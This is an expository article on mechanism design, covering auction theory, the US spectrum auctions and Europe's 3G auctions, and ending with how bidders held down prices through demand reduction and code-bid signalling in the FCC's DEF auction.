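# Auctions and matching systems in practice: how mechanism design has fared with real participants

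## What does mechanism design promise, and what does it assume about the players?

Mechanism design is the part of game theory concerned with choosing the rules of a game so that self-interested players produce a wanted result. In most game theory, the rules are given and the theorist works out how people will play. A mechanism designer starts with the result, for instance that a radio licence should go to the company that can make the most use of it, and looks for rules that produce it. Since the 1990s, governments and companies have used such designs to sell radio spectrum, advertising space and electricity, and to assign doctors to hospitals and children to schools. These markets are also useful for testing game theory because their rules are explicit and the players' bids and rankings are recorded.

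Auction theory dates from 1961, when William Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* compared the usual ways of selling a single object and proposed a new one. Leonid Hurwicz had already begun to treat economic institutions as sets of rules that an economist could compare, and in 1981 Roger Myerson worked out which auction earns a seller the most. Robert Wilson and his former student Paul Milgrom extended the theory to objects whose worth no bidder knows for certain. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), they also developed the format of the American spectrum auction of 1994, partly with Preston McAfee. Alvin Roth did comparable work on markets that match people with institutions, where price alone does not decide who goes where. All of these economists except McAfee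 have won the Nobel prize in economics, from Vickrey in 1996 to Wilson and Milgrom in 2020.

### Games, equilibria and mechanisms

A game consists of players, the strategies open to each of them, and the payoff each receives for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan. In a sealed-bid auction, it specifies what a bidder will offer for every value the object might have to them. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by deviating alone, although two players who deviate together may both gain. A dominant strategy does at least as well as any other whatever the other players do, so a player who has one does not need to predict what the others will do.

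A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' bids or rankings into an allocation and, where money changes hands, payments. Hurwicz's Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), used an election to distinguish the mechanism from the game. The mechanism determines who takes office for any given set of votes, while the game also includes how each voter feels about that outcome. Legislators can change the mechanism directly, but they have to take voters' preferences as given. A mechanism is strategy-proof if reporting one's true values or preferences is a dominant strategy.

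An item has private value if each bidder knows what it is worth to them. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2020* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020) gives the example of a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity, where what other people would pay does not change what the dinner is worth to you. An item has common value if it is worth the same to every bidder but each can only estimate that worth, as with an unexplored oil field. The bidder with the most optimistic estimate tends to win such an auction and overpay, which economists call the winner's curse. Careful bidders offer less to allow for this. Most real sales involve both kinds of value.

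Designers usually judge an auction by its efficiency or by the seller's revenue, and these two aims can conflict. An auction is efficient if the object goes to whoever values it most.

### The second-price auction

Ada, Ben and Cora bid for a painting that is worth 10 to Ada, 7 to Ben and 4 to Cora. Each hands in one sealed bid. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid their values, Ada wins, pays 7 and comes out 3 ahead.

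Whether Ada could do better with a different bid depends only on the highest bid among her rivals, and there are three cases.

- The highest rival bid is below 10, say 7. Bidding 10 wins the painting for 7, a gain of 3. Any other bid above 7 brings exactly the same gain, since her own bid does not set the price. A bid below 7 loses the painting and the 3.
- The highest rival bid is above 10, say 12. Bidding 10 loses and costs nothing, and so does any other bid below 12. A bid above 12 wins, and Ada pays 12 for something worth 10 to her.
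- The highest rival bid is exactly 10. Ada gains nothing whether she wins or loses.

No other bid ever does better for Ada than 10, so bidding 10 is her dominant strategy. Bidding their own values is likewise dominant for the others. If Ben bid 11 against Ada's 10, for example, he would win the auction but lose 3. Shading one's bid, or bidding below one's value, is a dominated choice in this auction, meaning that it never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse.

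The argument holds whatever Ada believes about Ben and Cora. Vickrey counted this among the format's main advantages, because bidders do not have to study the market. He designed it as a sealed-bid counterpart of the auction with rising open bids. In that auction too, a bidder with a private value should stay in until the price reaches that value, and the bidding stops at about the second-highest value.

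### The first-price auction and revenue equivalence

In a first-price auction, the highest sealed bid wins and the winner pays it. A bidder who bids their full value gains nothing, even if they win. A lower bid leaves more profit if it wins but is less likely to win, and the best bid depends on how the others bid. Bidders therefore have no dominant strategy, and theorists have to look for an equilibrium.

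Take two bidders whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. Each knows their own value and knows the odds for the other's. Suppose Ben always bids half his value. If Ada, whose value is v, bids b, she wins whenever Ben's value is below 2b, which has probability 2b/100. Her expected gain is

(v − b) × 2b/100.

This expression is zero at b = 0 and b = v, and it peaks midway, at b = v/2. With a value of 80 she should bid 40, because she then wins four times in five and gains 40 each time, for an average of 32. Bids of 30 and 50 each average 30. Bidding half one's value is the best reply to a rival who does the same, so the pair of strategies is an equilibrium. Vickrey found that with N bidders, each bids (N − 1)/N of their value, so with ten bidders each would bid 90 per cent.

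The seller's average revenue is the same in both auctions. The higher of two such values averages 66.7, and the winner of the first-price auction pays half of it, which averages 33.3. In the second-price auction the price is the lower of the two values, which also averages 33.3. But the price varies more in the second-price auction, and by Vickrey's formula its variance is four times as large when there are two bidders.

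The match is an instance of the revenue equivalence theorem, of which Klemperer (2002), in *Using and Abusing Economic Theory*, gives a typical statement. The theorem assumes a fixed number of risk-neutral buyers, who care about their average gain and not its variability. Each buyer has private information about the object's worth, called a signal, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Under these assumptions, all auctions bring the same expected revenue if the object always goes to the buyer with the highest signal and a buyer with the lowest possible signal expects to gain nothing.

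The result can fail when one of its conditions doesn't hold. Suppose the seller in the two-bidder example refuses any price below 50, as Myerson's theory of the optimal auction recommends here. A quarter of the time, both bidders value the object at less than 50 and it stays unsold. Half the time, only one bidder values it at more than 50 and pays 50. In the remaining quarter, both do, and the price averages 66.7. Expected revenue rises from 33.3 to 41.7, but some efficiency is lost because the object sometimes goes unsold. The result can also fail when bidders differ. Vickrey studied a case in which one bidder's value is random and the other's is fixed and known to both. On a scale of 0 to 100, the first-price auction earns more than the second-price auction when the fixed value is above about 43, and less when it is below.

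Klemperer adds conditions that the usual wording of the theorem leaves implicit, including that bidders agree on the odds, that they play an equilibrium without colluding, and that the choice of format does not affect who takes part. He considers the theorem a reasonable approximation and concludes, it seems rightly, that a seller should choose between formats by looking at the factors the theorem assumes away.

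The two auctions also differ in how well a bidder must predict her rivals' bids. Ada's honest bid in the second-price auction is right however Ben bids, but her half-value bid in the first-price auction is right only if his bids are roughly what she expects. If Ben bid a quarter of his value, he would never go above 25, and Ada, with a value of 80, should bid 25 rather than 40. A departure from equilibrium in a first-price auction may therefore be a good reply to someone else's departure. In a second-price auction with private values, another bidder's departure never makes it better to bid something other than one's true value.

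### The revelation principle and its limits

A designer could in principle invent any number of rounds, forms and bidding languages, but the revelation principle narrows the search. If a mechanism produces some result in equilibrium, a simpler mechanism that asks everyone to report their private information can produce the same result. Honest reporting is an equilibrium of this simpler mechanism. In a first-price auction, for example, a clerk could ask Ada and Ben for their values, halve both figures and enter the results as bids. Ada would have bid half her value anyway, so she can do no better than tell the clerk the truth.

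Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the revelation principle in 1973, and Myerson and others generalised it later in the decade. The principle is a tool for proofs, and nobody has to run the direct mechanism it describes. In *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, a survey of the field, Novikov (2026) notes that the principle guarantees an honest equilibrium exists but does not rule out other equilibria with worse results, which matters in practice.

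Because the principle covers all mechanisms, it also lets theorists prove that some goals are unattainable. The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007) uses the sale of a piano as an example. The owner and one possible buyer each know only their own valuation. Ideally they trade whenever the buyer values the piano more, but the owner gains by overstating and the buyer by understating. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism with voluntary participation and no outside subsidy can secure every worthwhile trade. If both values are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, the best attainable rule has them trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the owner's by at least 25, so a piano worth 50 to its owner and 70 to the buyer goes unsold. This rule secures about 84 per cent of the possible gains.

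Mechanisms without payments face a stricter limit. Gibbard and Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that if there are three or more possible outcomes and people may rank them in any order, any strategy-proof rule that leaves every outcome possible must let one person decide. Useful strategy-proof mechanisms therefore exist only where preferences have more structure. Payments provide one such structure, and school and hospital assignment provides another, since applicants care about their own place and not about the whole list.

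### VCG pricing

Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) pricing extends the second-price idea to many items and to packages of them. Participants report what each package is worth to them. The auctioneer picks the allocation with the highest total reported value, and each winner pays the loss that their presence causes the other bidders. In the notation of Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, bidder n pays

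p_n = α_n − Σ v_m(x*_m), summed over all bidders m other than n.

Here x*_m is what bidder m receives in the chosen allocation, and v_m is that bidder's reported value for it. α_n is the greatest total value the other bidders could have had if bidder n had received nothing.

Suppose Ada and Ben report these values for two items:

| Bidder | Item A | Item B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10 | 4 | 12 |
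| Ben | 6 | 7 | 11 |

The best allocation gives A to Ada and B to Ben, for a total value of 17. Without Ada, Ben would take both items and get a value of 11. With her there he gets 7, so she pays the difference, 4. Without Ben, Ada would get 12, and with him there she gets 10, so he pays 2. By the same formula, Ada pays 7 in the single-painting auction, the value Ben would have gotten without her.

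The formula makes honesty a dominant strategy. Ada's gain is her true value for what she receives, plus the reported value of what the others receive, minus α. She cannot influence α, because it depends only on the others' reports. If she reports truthfully, the auctioneer maximises the rest of the sum, so a false report cannot increase her gain. Ausubel and Milgrom cite theorems showing that, under weak conditions, VCG is the only mechanism based on reported values that is strategy-proof and efficient and charges losers nothing. They also say that it is rarely used in practice, if at all, partly because its revenue can be very low even when competition is strong.

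### What the results take for granted

The arguments above rest on assumptions about the players and about the person running the game.

- Players know their own values. Ada could bid 10 because she knew that the painting was worth 10 to her. An oil company has only a geological survey to go on, and would revise its estimate if it saw a rival's.
- Players care only about their own allocation and payment. Ben expects to lose anyway, and by bidding 9 he can make Ada pay 9 instead of 7. If he competes with her elsewhere, he may think that worth some risk.
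- Players do not coordinate. Vickrey ruled out collusion, side payments, communication and signalling before he solved for an equilibrium, and his argument for the second-price auction carries the same proviso.
- Players cannot act outside the rules. Having won at 7, Ada pays 7. She does not walk away from the purchase, and she has not entered a second time under a false name.
- Players understand the rules well enough to find their best strategy. As Novikov remarks, strategy-proofness is no guarantee that participants will work out their dominant strategy and use it.
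- The designer keeps to the rules. A seller who has seen Ada's bid of 10 could slip in a fake one at 9.99. Vickrey saw this danger and suggested that a trustworthy third party should hold and certify all the bids.

A good design cannot always guarantee that last assumption. Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li, whose result Novikov reports, call an auction credible if the organiser gains nothing from breaking the rules in ways the bidders cannot detect. They proved that a revenue-maximising auction can have at most two of three properties: being credible, being strategy-proof and finishing in a single round of bids.

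### Three ways for practice to depart from prediction

When a real auction or matching system turns out differently from the prediction, players may have exploited something the model left out. Suppose Ada and Ben meet before the sale and agree that Ben will bid nothing. Ada then wins and pays 4, Cora's bid, instead of 7, and she gives Ben 1 in return. Both are better off, and Ben has no reason to break the deal at the auction, because Ada's bid of 10 would beat him anyway. Considering only the auction, his bid of zero looks like a dominated choice. In the larger game, which includes the meeting and the side payment, it earned him 1, while honest bidding would have earned him nothing.

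Hurwicz wrote that the designer wants people to play the "legal game", which contains only the strategies the mechanism provides, but they actually play the "true game", which also contains whatever else they are able to do. He rejected the common claim that an equilibrium enforces itself, because it makes other legal strategies unprofitable while illegal ones may still be profitable. Many of the options outside the mechanism break no rule. Roth (2018), in *Marketplaces, Markets, and Market Design*, stresses that a marketplace is often a small part of a large market, so its participants have many options the designer didn't write down. Using such outside options can wreck a design and still be what game theory predicts once the analyst models the right game.

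That defence is risky because an analyst who is free to add grudges, side payments and future dealings after the fact can explain almost any behaviour as an equilibrium. The larger game is credible only if there is separate evidence for the added element, such as a record of the meeting, or if it yields a further testable prediction.

Players may also miss their best strategy. If Ada bids 6 because she hopes for a bargain, Ben wins and she misses a gain of 3. Her bid doesn't make sense even in a wider view of the situation. Laboratory subjects often make the opposite mistake and bid above their values in second-price auctions. Unlike Ben's bid of zero, these mistakes are evidence against equilibrium theory as a description of how people behave.

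Finally, the designer may depart from the theory. If the seller plants a bid, or a ministry changes the rules a month before the sale, the result tests a mechanism that no theorist proposed. Klemperer criticizes economists who excuse failure by saying that politicians did not follow their design. He argues that economists need designs that still work after the changes officials are likely to make, just as doctors have to allow for patients who do not take all their pills.

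These explanations are harder to tell apart in data than in theory. Suppose Ada, with her value of 10, bids 8 in a second-price auction. She may have misunderstood the pricing rule. She may belong to a bidding ring that told her to bid low. Or she may suspect that the seller will plant a bid just under hers, in which case she is in effect facing a first-price auction and is right to bid below her value. The recorded bid is 8 in each case, and an outside researcher usually doesn't even know that the painting was worth 10 to her.

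## How did economists design the spectrum auctions, and how well did they work?

Radio spectrum auctions were the first large test of these ideas. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses companies to transmit on particular frequencies, used to choose between applicants in comparative hearings, where each argued that it would serve the public best. The hearings and subsequent court challenges took years. In 1982 Congress replaced them with lotteries, and the chance of a windfall drew nearly 400,000 applications for cellular licences. McAfee, McMillan and Wilkie, in *The Greatest Auction in History*, point out that a lottery gives a licence to the company that values it most only by chance. Resale corrected this slowly, and ownership of cellular spectrum was still fragmented twelve years later.

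Ronald Coase proposed auctioning spectrum in 1959. Congress authorised it in August 1993 and gave the FCC a year to begin. Congress wanted efficient use of the spectrum, rapid deployment, a wide variety of licence holders and some of the spectrum's value returned to the public. Neither the FCC nor the likely bidders had experience of auctions, so both hired academics. John McMillan advised the FCC, while Milgrom, Wilson, McAfee and several others advised the telecom companies. The first auction opened on 25 July 1994.

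### The simultaneous multiple-round auction

At first, most of the economists favoured selling the licences one after another, as an auction house sells paintings. In such a sale, a company bidding on an early licence has to guess what the later ones will cost. Supporters also disagreed about the order. The proposals included largest to smallest, smallest to largest, east to west and west to east, and each suited some companies better than others.

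The FCC instead adopted the simultaneous multiple-round auction, which sells many licences at once. In each round, companies bid by computer on as many licences as they are eligible for. The highest offer on each licence becomes its standing high bid, and the next offer must exceed it by a set percentage, called the increment. Bidding on all the licences ends when a round passes with no new bids on any of them.

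Suppose Ada's company has the standing high bid of $100 million on the North licence, Ben's has the standing high bid of $80 million on the South licence, and each new bid must be 10 per cent higher than the last. If Cora's company bids $110 million for North, Ada can bid $121 million for it or switch to South for $88 million. She can switch even if nobody has bid on South for ten rounds, because South stays open as long as bidding continues on any licence. This freedom to switch should keep the prices of similar licences close.

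Without a further rule, every company would prefer to wait, see what the others will pay and then pick the bargains. If all of them waited, nobody would bid. Milgrom and Wilson's solution was an activity rule, which limits later bids according to earlier ones. Under a 50 per cent rule, a company that hopes to win 12 licences must hold the standing high bid or make a new bid on at least six of them in every round. If it does less, it loses some of its eligibility to bid in later rounds. Because licences differ in size, the FCC soon began to measure activity by bandwidth multiplied by population.

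A low activity requirement lets companies switch between licences more easily, but it can stall the auction. If companies need to bid on only a third of what they want, prices may stop rising while they still want three times as many licences as exist. The first auctions therefore raised the requirement in stages, from 33 to 67 to 100 per cent.

Milgrom also argued for large bid increments. Halving the increment roughly doubles the length of the auction, and a large increment does harm only when the company with the highest value is unwilling to bid a full increment above the runner-up. The loss is then at most one increment, and the chance of two values being that close is proportional to the increment. The expected loss therefore grows with the square of the increment, so a 10 per cent increment reduces efficiency by only about 1 per cent. Most of the economists accepted this argument,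 but the FCC did not, and chose to vary the increment with the amount of competition in earlier rounds.

### The exposure problem

Licences are often worth more together than apart, for instance because customers can travel between regions without losing service. A company that bids for such a set may win only part of it and pay more than that part is worth on its own. Economists call this the exposure problem.

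McAfee and colleagues give the example of a bidder that values two licences at $1 each but at $3 as a pair. If it expects the second licence to cost no more than $1, it can reasonably pay $2 for the first. But if the price of the second then climbs to $2, the bidder loses $1 whether it buys the second licence, paying $4 for a pair worth $3, or stops with a single licence worth $1 that cost $2.

Selling the licences simultaneously helps because the bidder can watch both prices before committing, but it is still exposed if bidding on one licence ends early. *Winning Play in Spectrum Auctions* (Bulow, Levin and Milgrom, 2009) gives the example of a company that values licences A and B at 10 together and at nothing separately. Rivals will push the price of A to between 0 and 10 and the price of B to between 0 and 6, with every price in each range equally likely.

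If B sells first, the company should bid up to 5 for it, since the chance to add A afterwards is worth 5 on average, and its expected profit is about 2.08. If A sells first, it should bid up to 7, and its expected profit is 2.45. Its expected profit is highest, at 2.53, if both prices rise together to 6 for A and 2 for B and it quits at that point unless a rival has already dropped out. The company gains by learning the more uncertain price early, so it has a reason to push up the price of A faster than a bidder who only responded to current prices would.

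Several economists argued in 1994 for allowing bids on whole packages of licenses, which would remove the exposure problem. The FCC declined, partly because package bidding is complex and partly because companies that each want part of a package may not bid enough between them to beat a rival that wants all of it.

### What theory supplied

The designers could draw on some strong theoretical results about auctions of single objects. Milgrom and Robert Weber had shown in 1982 that open auctions with rising bids tend to earn more than sealed-bid auctions when bidders' private estimates are affiliated, which roughly means that a high estimate by one bidder makes high estimates by the others more likely. Open bidding reveals some of this private information during the auction, so bidders profit less from it. It also makes the bidder with the highest value more likely to win, because a strong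 bidder who has bid too low can bid again.

Nobody could solve for an equilibrium of the full game, in which bidders with limited budgets competed for overlapping sets of many licences. McAfee and colleagues concede that economic analysis gave little guidance on how companies would assemble efficient sets of licences. Milgrom published the nearest thing to a general result in 2000, six years after the first sale. He showed that prices stop near the level where supply equals demand if bidders regard licences as substitutes and, in each round, bid for whatever is most profitable at current prices. The theorem assumes this behaviour without showing it to be an equilibrium, and it doesn't cover licences that are worth more together.

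The designers therefore reasoned from principles, such as revealing information to bidders and making it easy for them to switch between licences, and argued over the details in filings to the FCC. Charles Plott, an experimental economist at Caltech, also tested versions of the rules on paid subjects. Because the designers worked this way, there is no predicted set of bids to compare with the real ones, only broader expectations, such as similar licences selling at similar prices. This limits what the spectrum auctions can show about equilibrium theory.

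### Whose design was it?

McAfee and colleagues credit the result to good theory and public spirit. The FCC had no old auction method to protect, its chairman, Reed Hundt, resisted industry pressure, and the academics, they write, were generally unwilling to defend their clients' goals when these conflicted with the public interest. Edward Nik-Khah is more critical in *A Tale of Two Auctions* (2008). He stresses that telecom firms were paying most of the theorists and argues that the firms' interests shaped the auctions more than game theory did.

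The designers do not mention Nik-Khah, but their account amounts to a reply. They write that companies paid economists, who argued for efficiency anyway. The designers were interested parties, since McMillan had worked for the FCC and McAfee for a bidder, and some of their own evidence supports Nik-Khah. MCI, the only major telephone company without spectrum, campaigned for a single national licence, which would have been awkward for rivals that already held regional ones. McAfee and colleagues call this an obvious case of self-interested lobbying. But the companies often wanted different things, and their disagreement over the order of a sequential sale helped lead to a simultaneous one, so industry does not seem to have simply dictated the design.

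The claim that the academics were independent becomes harder to defend once the bidding begins. Klemperer (2002), in *What Really Matters in Auction Design*, describes how Pacific Telephone, California's local phone company, prepared for the 1995 sale of mobile licences. It hired a prominent auction theorist to give the rest of the industry seminars on the winner's curse. The lesson was that anyone who outbid a company with Pacific's local knowledge had probably paid too much. The Los Angeles licence sold for $26 per head of population. The Chicago licence, which the industry considered less valuable, sold for $31 per head in an auction that the city's main local phone company was not eligible to enter. Comparing two cities proves little about the seminars' effect, but their purpose was to weaken competition for a public asset.

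Congress wanted a wide variety of licence holders, but the discounts meant to achieve this had mixed results. In the first auction of paging licences, small firms and firms owned by women or minorities could claim a 25 per cent discount, but they won nothing. In the second, the discount was 40 per cent and they won every licence to which it applied. McAfee and colleagues suspect that some of these firms were set up to collect the discount.

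### Prices and efficiency

In the early sales, similar licences sold at similar prices, as expected. Largely for that reason, Peter Cramton, who had advised bidders, judged the auctions favourably in *The FCC Spectrum Auctions: An Early Assessment* (1997). McAfee and colleagues cite the second paging auction, which offered six frequency bands in each of five regions. Bidders assembled four of the six bands into national sets, and only one price was inconsistent with the others, after a bidder's attempt to game the auction had failed.

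Similar prices are only weak evidence of efficiency, since companies that tacitly shared out the licences would also pay similar prices. In *Measuring the Efficiency of an FCC Spectrum Auction* (2013), Jeremy Fox and Patrick Bajari instead examined which companies won which licences. They studied the C-block sale of 1995–96, which divided the country into several hundred small licences. To infer what licences were worth to each company, they assumed that no two winners could have increased total value by swapping licences. They estimated that selling four large regional licences would have created nearly 50% more value. Because their method assumes there were no gains from simple swaps, the estimate is mainly about licence size. It suggests that bidders did not combine the small licences back into large regions.

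In 2006 even similar licences did not sell for similar prices. The FCC offered 1,122 licences covering 90 megahertz (MHz) of spectrum across the country, with 40 MHz in large regional licences and 50 MHz in smaller ones. SpectrumCo, a consortium of cable television companies, wanted to enter the mobile business and needed all the big cities. Because prices of the regional licences were rising in step, it faced a serious risk of winning the interior of the country and then finding that it could not afford the coasts.

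In the ninth round, SpectrumCo doubled the prices of the regional licences for the Northeast and the West. As in the example of A and B, it wanted to learn the most uncertain prices first. Its closest rival, a consortium of satellite television companies, had a few hours to decide whether to risk hundreds of millions of dollars more, and soon left the auction.

SpectrumCo then forecast the final prices. Its advisers added up every company's bids in each round, including losing bids, and saw that the total had peaked at $14.2 billion. If most large bidders had fixed budgets and meant to spend them, final revenue would be close to that peak, and it turned out to be $13.9 billion. Bidders were committing so much of this money to the regional licences that the smaller ones would have to sell cheaply, so SpectrumCo switched to bidding on those.

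SpectrumCo won licences covering 91 per cent of the population for $2.4 billion, or $0.45 per MHz per person. The four largest established operators in the auction paid $0.68 on average. Bulow and colleagues, who had advised SpectrumCo, put its saving at more than $1.1 billion. One of the four operators, MetroPCS, bought mainly in dense cities, where spectrum costs more. Without MetroPCS, the average falls to about $0.64, which still leaves a saving of around $1 billion.

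If the other companies had forecast equally well, they would have moved to the cheaper licences until the gap closed. The activity rule made that harder, because a company that has swapped one 30 MHz licence for three of 10 MHz can't easily swap back unless rivals outbid it on all three at once. But SpectrumCo faced the same rule. Bulow and colleagues suggest that the established operators put less effort into forecasting because they didn't have to decide whether to enter. They compare such errors to those of chess grandmasters, whose play also changes as they learn. The comparison is a fair defence of the bidders' intelligence, but it implies that they were not playing an equilibrium of the usual kind. The forecasting method also has limits. In 2008, total bids peaked at $25.6 billion but the sale raised only $19.6 billion, mostly because Google stopped bidding once the price was high enough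 to trigger a rule it had lobbied for.

### Europe's 3G auctions

In 2000, six European countries auctioned very similar licences for third-generation (3G) mobile phones, all with rising bids. Klemperer reports that the revenues differed by a factor of more than thirty.

| Country, in order of sale | Revenue per head (euros) |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 650 |
| Netherlands | 170 |
| Germany | 615 |
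| Italy | 240 |
| Austria | 100 |
| Switzerland | 20 |

Klemperer, who advised the British government, argues that auction design depends mostly on attracting bidders and preventing collusion. Much of auction theory, like the revenue equivalence theorem, assumes both problems away and studies refinements such as affiliation. In a real ascending auction, a weak company knows that a stronger one can always top its bid, so it may decide that taking part isn't worth the cost. If weak companies stay out, the strong ones can more easily divide the licences among themselves at low prices. The American designers had paid less attention to this danger and, according to McAfee and colleagues, did not expect organised conspiracy to be a problem.

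Switzerland had four licences, and no company could take more than one. A week before the auction there were nine bidders. At least one company hired consultants and gave up after learning how little chance it would have under ascending rules, and the government let others merge their bids at the last minute. Four bidders remained, so each got a licence at the reserve price, the minimum the seller would accept. The government had set this at about a thirtieth of what Britain and Germany had raised per head. Yet five days before the sale, its spokesman was predicting twenty times the reserve price.

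Britain also used rising bids, so the format cannot be the whole explanation. Britain had five licences and only four established operators, so at least one licence was certain to go to a newcomer. The Netherlands had five established operators for its five licences, which gave newcomers much less reason to try. For cases like the Dutch one, Klemperer proposes an "Anglo-Dutch" auction, in which the price rises until only a few bidders are left, who then make final sealed offers. A weaker company has a reason to enter because it might win that last stage.

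Investors lost enthusiasm for telecoms during 2000, and the two poorest results came last, so timing probably explains a good part of the decline. It does not explain the Dutch result or the size of the Swiss failure. The Dutch sale took place between the British and German ones but raised little more than a quarter as much per head as either. Days before the Italian and Swiss auctions, analysts and officials were still forecasting more than 400 euros a head. Klemperer concludes from such evidence that the licences were worth between 300 and 700 euros a head in all six sales. If so, a fall from the top to the bottom of that range could account for more than half of the 630-euro gap between the British and Swiss results, but Switzerland would still have sold licences worth at least 300 euros a head for 20.

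Affiliation, by contrast, explains almost nothing here. Klemperer cites calculations by John Riley and Huagang Li which suggest that it might make the difference between 640 and 650 euros a head when bidders value a licence at 700. He criticises the choice of model more than game theory itself, which also makes the much simpler prediction that weak companies, if rational, will stay out of contests they expect to lose. Revenue is also an incomplete measure of success, and he found no clear evidence that the six countries differed in how efficiently they allocated the licences.

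### The auctions of 2026 and 2027

The simultaneous multiple-round auction is still in use. The FCC will use it to sell 132 permits for FM radio stations in February 2027, according to RBR's *FCC Releases Details For Upcoming FM CP Auction*. For mobile licences, the FCC has moved to clock auctions, in which the seller announces one price after another and bidders say what they would buy at each.

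One of these, Auction 113, opened on 2 June 2026. It was the FCC's first auction since its legal authority to hold them lapsed in 2023. The "AWS-3" mobile licences it offered were on sale again partly because winners in an earlier auction had defaulted. Each licence had its own clock. The FCC's *Auction 113* results page lists 17 qualified bidders, seven of whom won all 200 licences between them after 72 rounds. The winners' bids totalled $3.57 billion.

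A larger sale will follow on 27 April 2027, when the FCC offers 160 MHz in the upper C-band. Neenan (2026), in *FCC Sets Upper C-band Auction Schedule*, calls it the first new mobile spectrum auction since 2022. The FCC proposed a format in July 2026 and adopted final procedures in November. Under the proposal, the spectrum in each area is split into identical 20 MHz blocks. Companies say how many blocks they want as the price rises, initially by 10 per cent a round. A separate phase then assigns specific frequencies to the winners.

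These rules would prevent much of what happened in 2006. Blocks in the same area share one clock price, so a company could not get the same coverage for less by bidding on another licence size. It also could not double a price to frighten a rival, because the system rejects any bid above the price the FCC has announced for the round. The activity rule remains, and so does the exposure problem, since companies cannot bid on packages of areas. The proposal also stops a company from reducing its demand in an area if that would leave blocks unsold. A newcomer that gives up on New York because of the price might therefore be unable to drop Los Angeles unless another company wants its blocks there.

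## How did bidders keep prices down in simultaneous auctions?

A company that wants several licences may bid for fewer than it wants, because each extra licence it bids for can raise the price of the ones it would have won anyway. Economists call this demand reduction. In an open auction, companies can also use their bids to signal to one another which licences each should give up.

### Taking one unit instead of fighting for two

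*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) illustrates demand reduction with two bidders, Ada and Ben, and two identical units. Each bidder values a second unit as much as the first. Each bidder's value per unit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and only that bidder knows it. The price starts at zero and rises while both bidders state how many units they want, a number they can lower but never raise. The auction stops when they want no more than two units in total, and they pay the current price for each unit.

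Suppose Ben values each unit at 60, and Ada has asked for one unit and will keep bidding on it until the price reaches her value. If Ben also asks for one, the auction ends at a price of zero and he gains 60. If he insists on two, he must wait for Ada to drop out and then pay her value for each unit. He outlasts her six times in ten. When he does, her value averages 30, so he gains an average of 30 on each unit, or 60 in all. His expected gain from insisting on two is therefore 0.6 × 60 = 36.

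A bidder with value v earns v²/100 on average by fighting and v by settling, which is more unless v is 100. Settling is also better later in the auction. At a price of P, a bidder who knows only that the rival's value is above P expects to earn (v − P)²/(100 − P) by fighting and earns v − P by settling. Both bidders therefore ask for one unit at the start, and the seller earns nothing. This is an equilibrium because neither bidder can gain by deviating alone.

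Splitting the units is also inefficient. If Ada's value is 90 and Ben's is 60, giving Ada both units produces a total value of 180, while splitting them produces only 150. Averaged over all possible values, splitting produces a total value of 100, compared with 133 if the bidder with the higher value always got both units. The seller would have earned 67 on average if both had bid honestly.

Cramton and Schwartz compare this with a sealed-bid version, in which both bidders name a price for each unit and the winners pay the highest losing bid. The zero-price split is an equilibrium there too, but so is both bidders bidding their true values for both units. In the open version, the split is the only equilibrium left if bidders avoid dominated choices and infer from a rival's continued bidding only that her value is above the current price. Ben can see Ada give way and respond at once, so the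 openness that the FCC's designers valued can make it easier for bidders to keep prices low.

### Code bids in the DEF auction

Because real licences aren't identical, companies that want to share them out also have to settle which ones each will give up. Cramton and Schwartz studied how bidders did this in the FCC's DEF auction, which ran from August 1996 to January 1997 and offered three licences, D, E and F, in each of 493 markets. Many of the markets were small, which made them easier to divide, and competition was light.

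After every round, the FCC published each bid and the bidder's name. Companies bid in whole dollars, often hundreds of thousands, so they could use the last three digits to give a market's number at almost no cost. Cramton and Schwartz call this a code bid. Their main example is a contest between US West and McLeod for the D licence in Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. McLeod also held the standing high bids on E licences in two Iowa markets, Waterloo and Marshalltown.

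| Round | Rochester | Waterloo | Marshalltown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | | McLeod $287,000 | McLeod $56,000 |
| 58 | McLeod $795,000 | | |
| 59 | US West $875,000 | US West $313,378 | |
| 60 | | McLeod $345,000 | |
| 62 | McLeod $963,000 | | |
| 64 | US West $1,059,000 | | US West $62,378 |
| 65 | | | McLeod $69,000 |

US West's bid of $313,378 on Waterloo ended in 378, Rochester's market number. McLeod could infer that it was being punished in Waterloo for bidding on Rochester. It took Waterloo back for $58,000 more than its earlier bid, but bid on Rochester again. US West then did the same in Marshalltown, and McLeod stopped bidding on Rochester. Klemperer points out that the punishment cost US West nothing, because McLeod outbid it on both Iowa licences.

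Bidders can send the same message without the digits, which only make it plainer. When NextWave and NorthCoast were competing for Canton, Ohio, NorthCoast bid on Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, where NextWave had held the high bid for more than a hundred rounds. NextWave paid more to recover Harrisburg and stopped competing for Canton. Cramton and Schwartz call this kind of bid, which contains no market number, a retaliating bid.

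To find more cases, they ran a program through all 23,157 bids. It picked out bids in markets where the bidder had shown no recent interest, if the bid displaced a rival that had just displaced the bidder somewhere else. They then checked the candidates by hand and threw out ambiguous ones, including some in which the rival had given way suspiciously fast. This left 37 bouts of signalling, 23 of them with code bids. In 19 bouts, the signaller won the licence it was after within five rounds of retaliating.

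### How much did signalling cost the government?

Only six of the 153 registered bidders signalled regularly, and they started 32 of the 37 bouts. These six won about 40 per cent of the spectrum, measured by population. On the D and E licences they paid about $2.50 per head of population, while the other bidders paid $4.34. On the F licences, which the FCC reserved for smaller companies and where competition was stronger, both groups paid about $1.66.

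Much of the price gap between signallers and other bidders on the D and E licences is due to Sprint, which did not signal and paid $6.16 a head. The other non-signallers paid $3.58. After adjusting for Sprint and for differences between markets, Cramton and Schwartz estimate that signallers paid about 31 per cent less than other bidders ($3.06 against $4.41).

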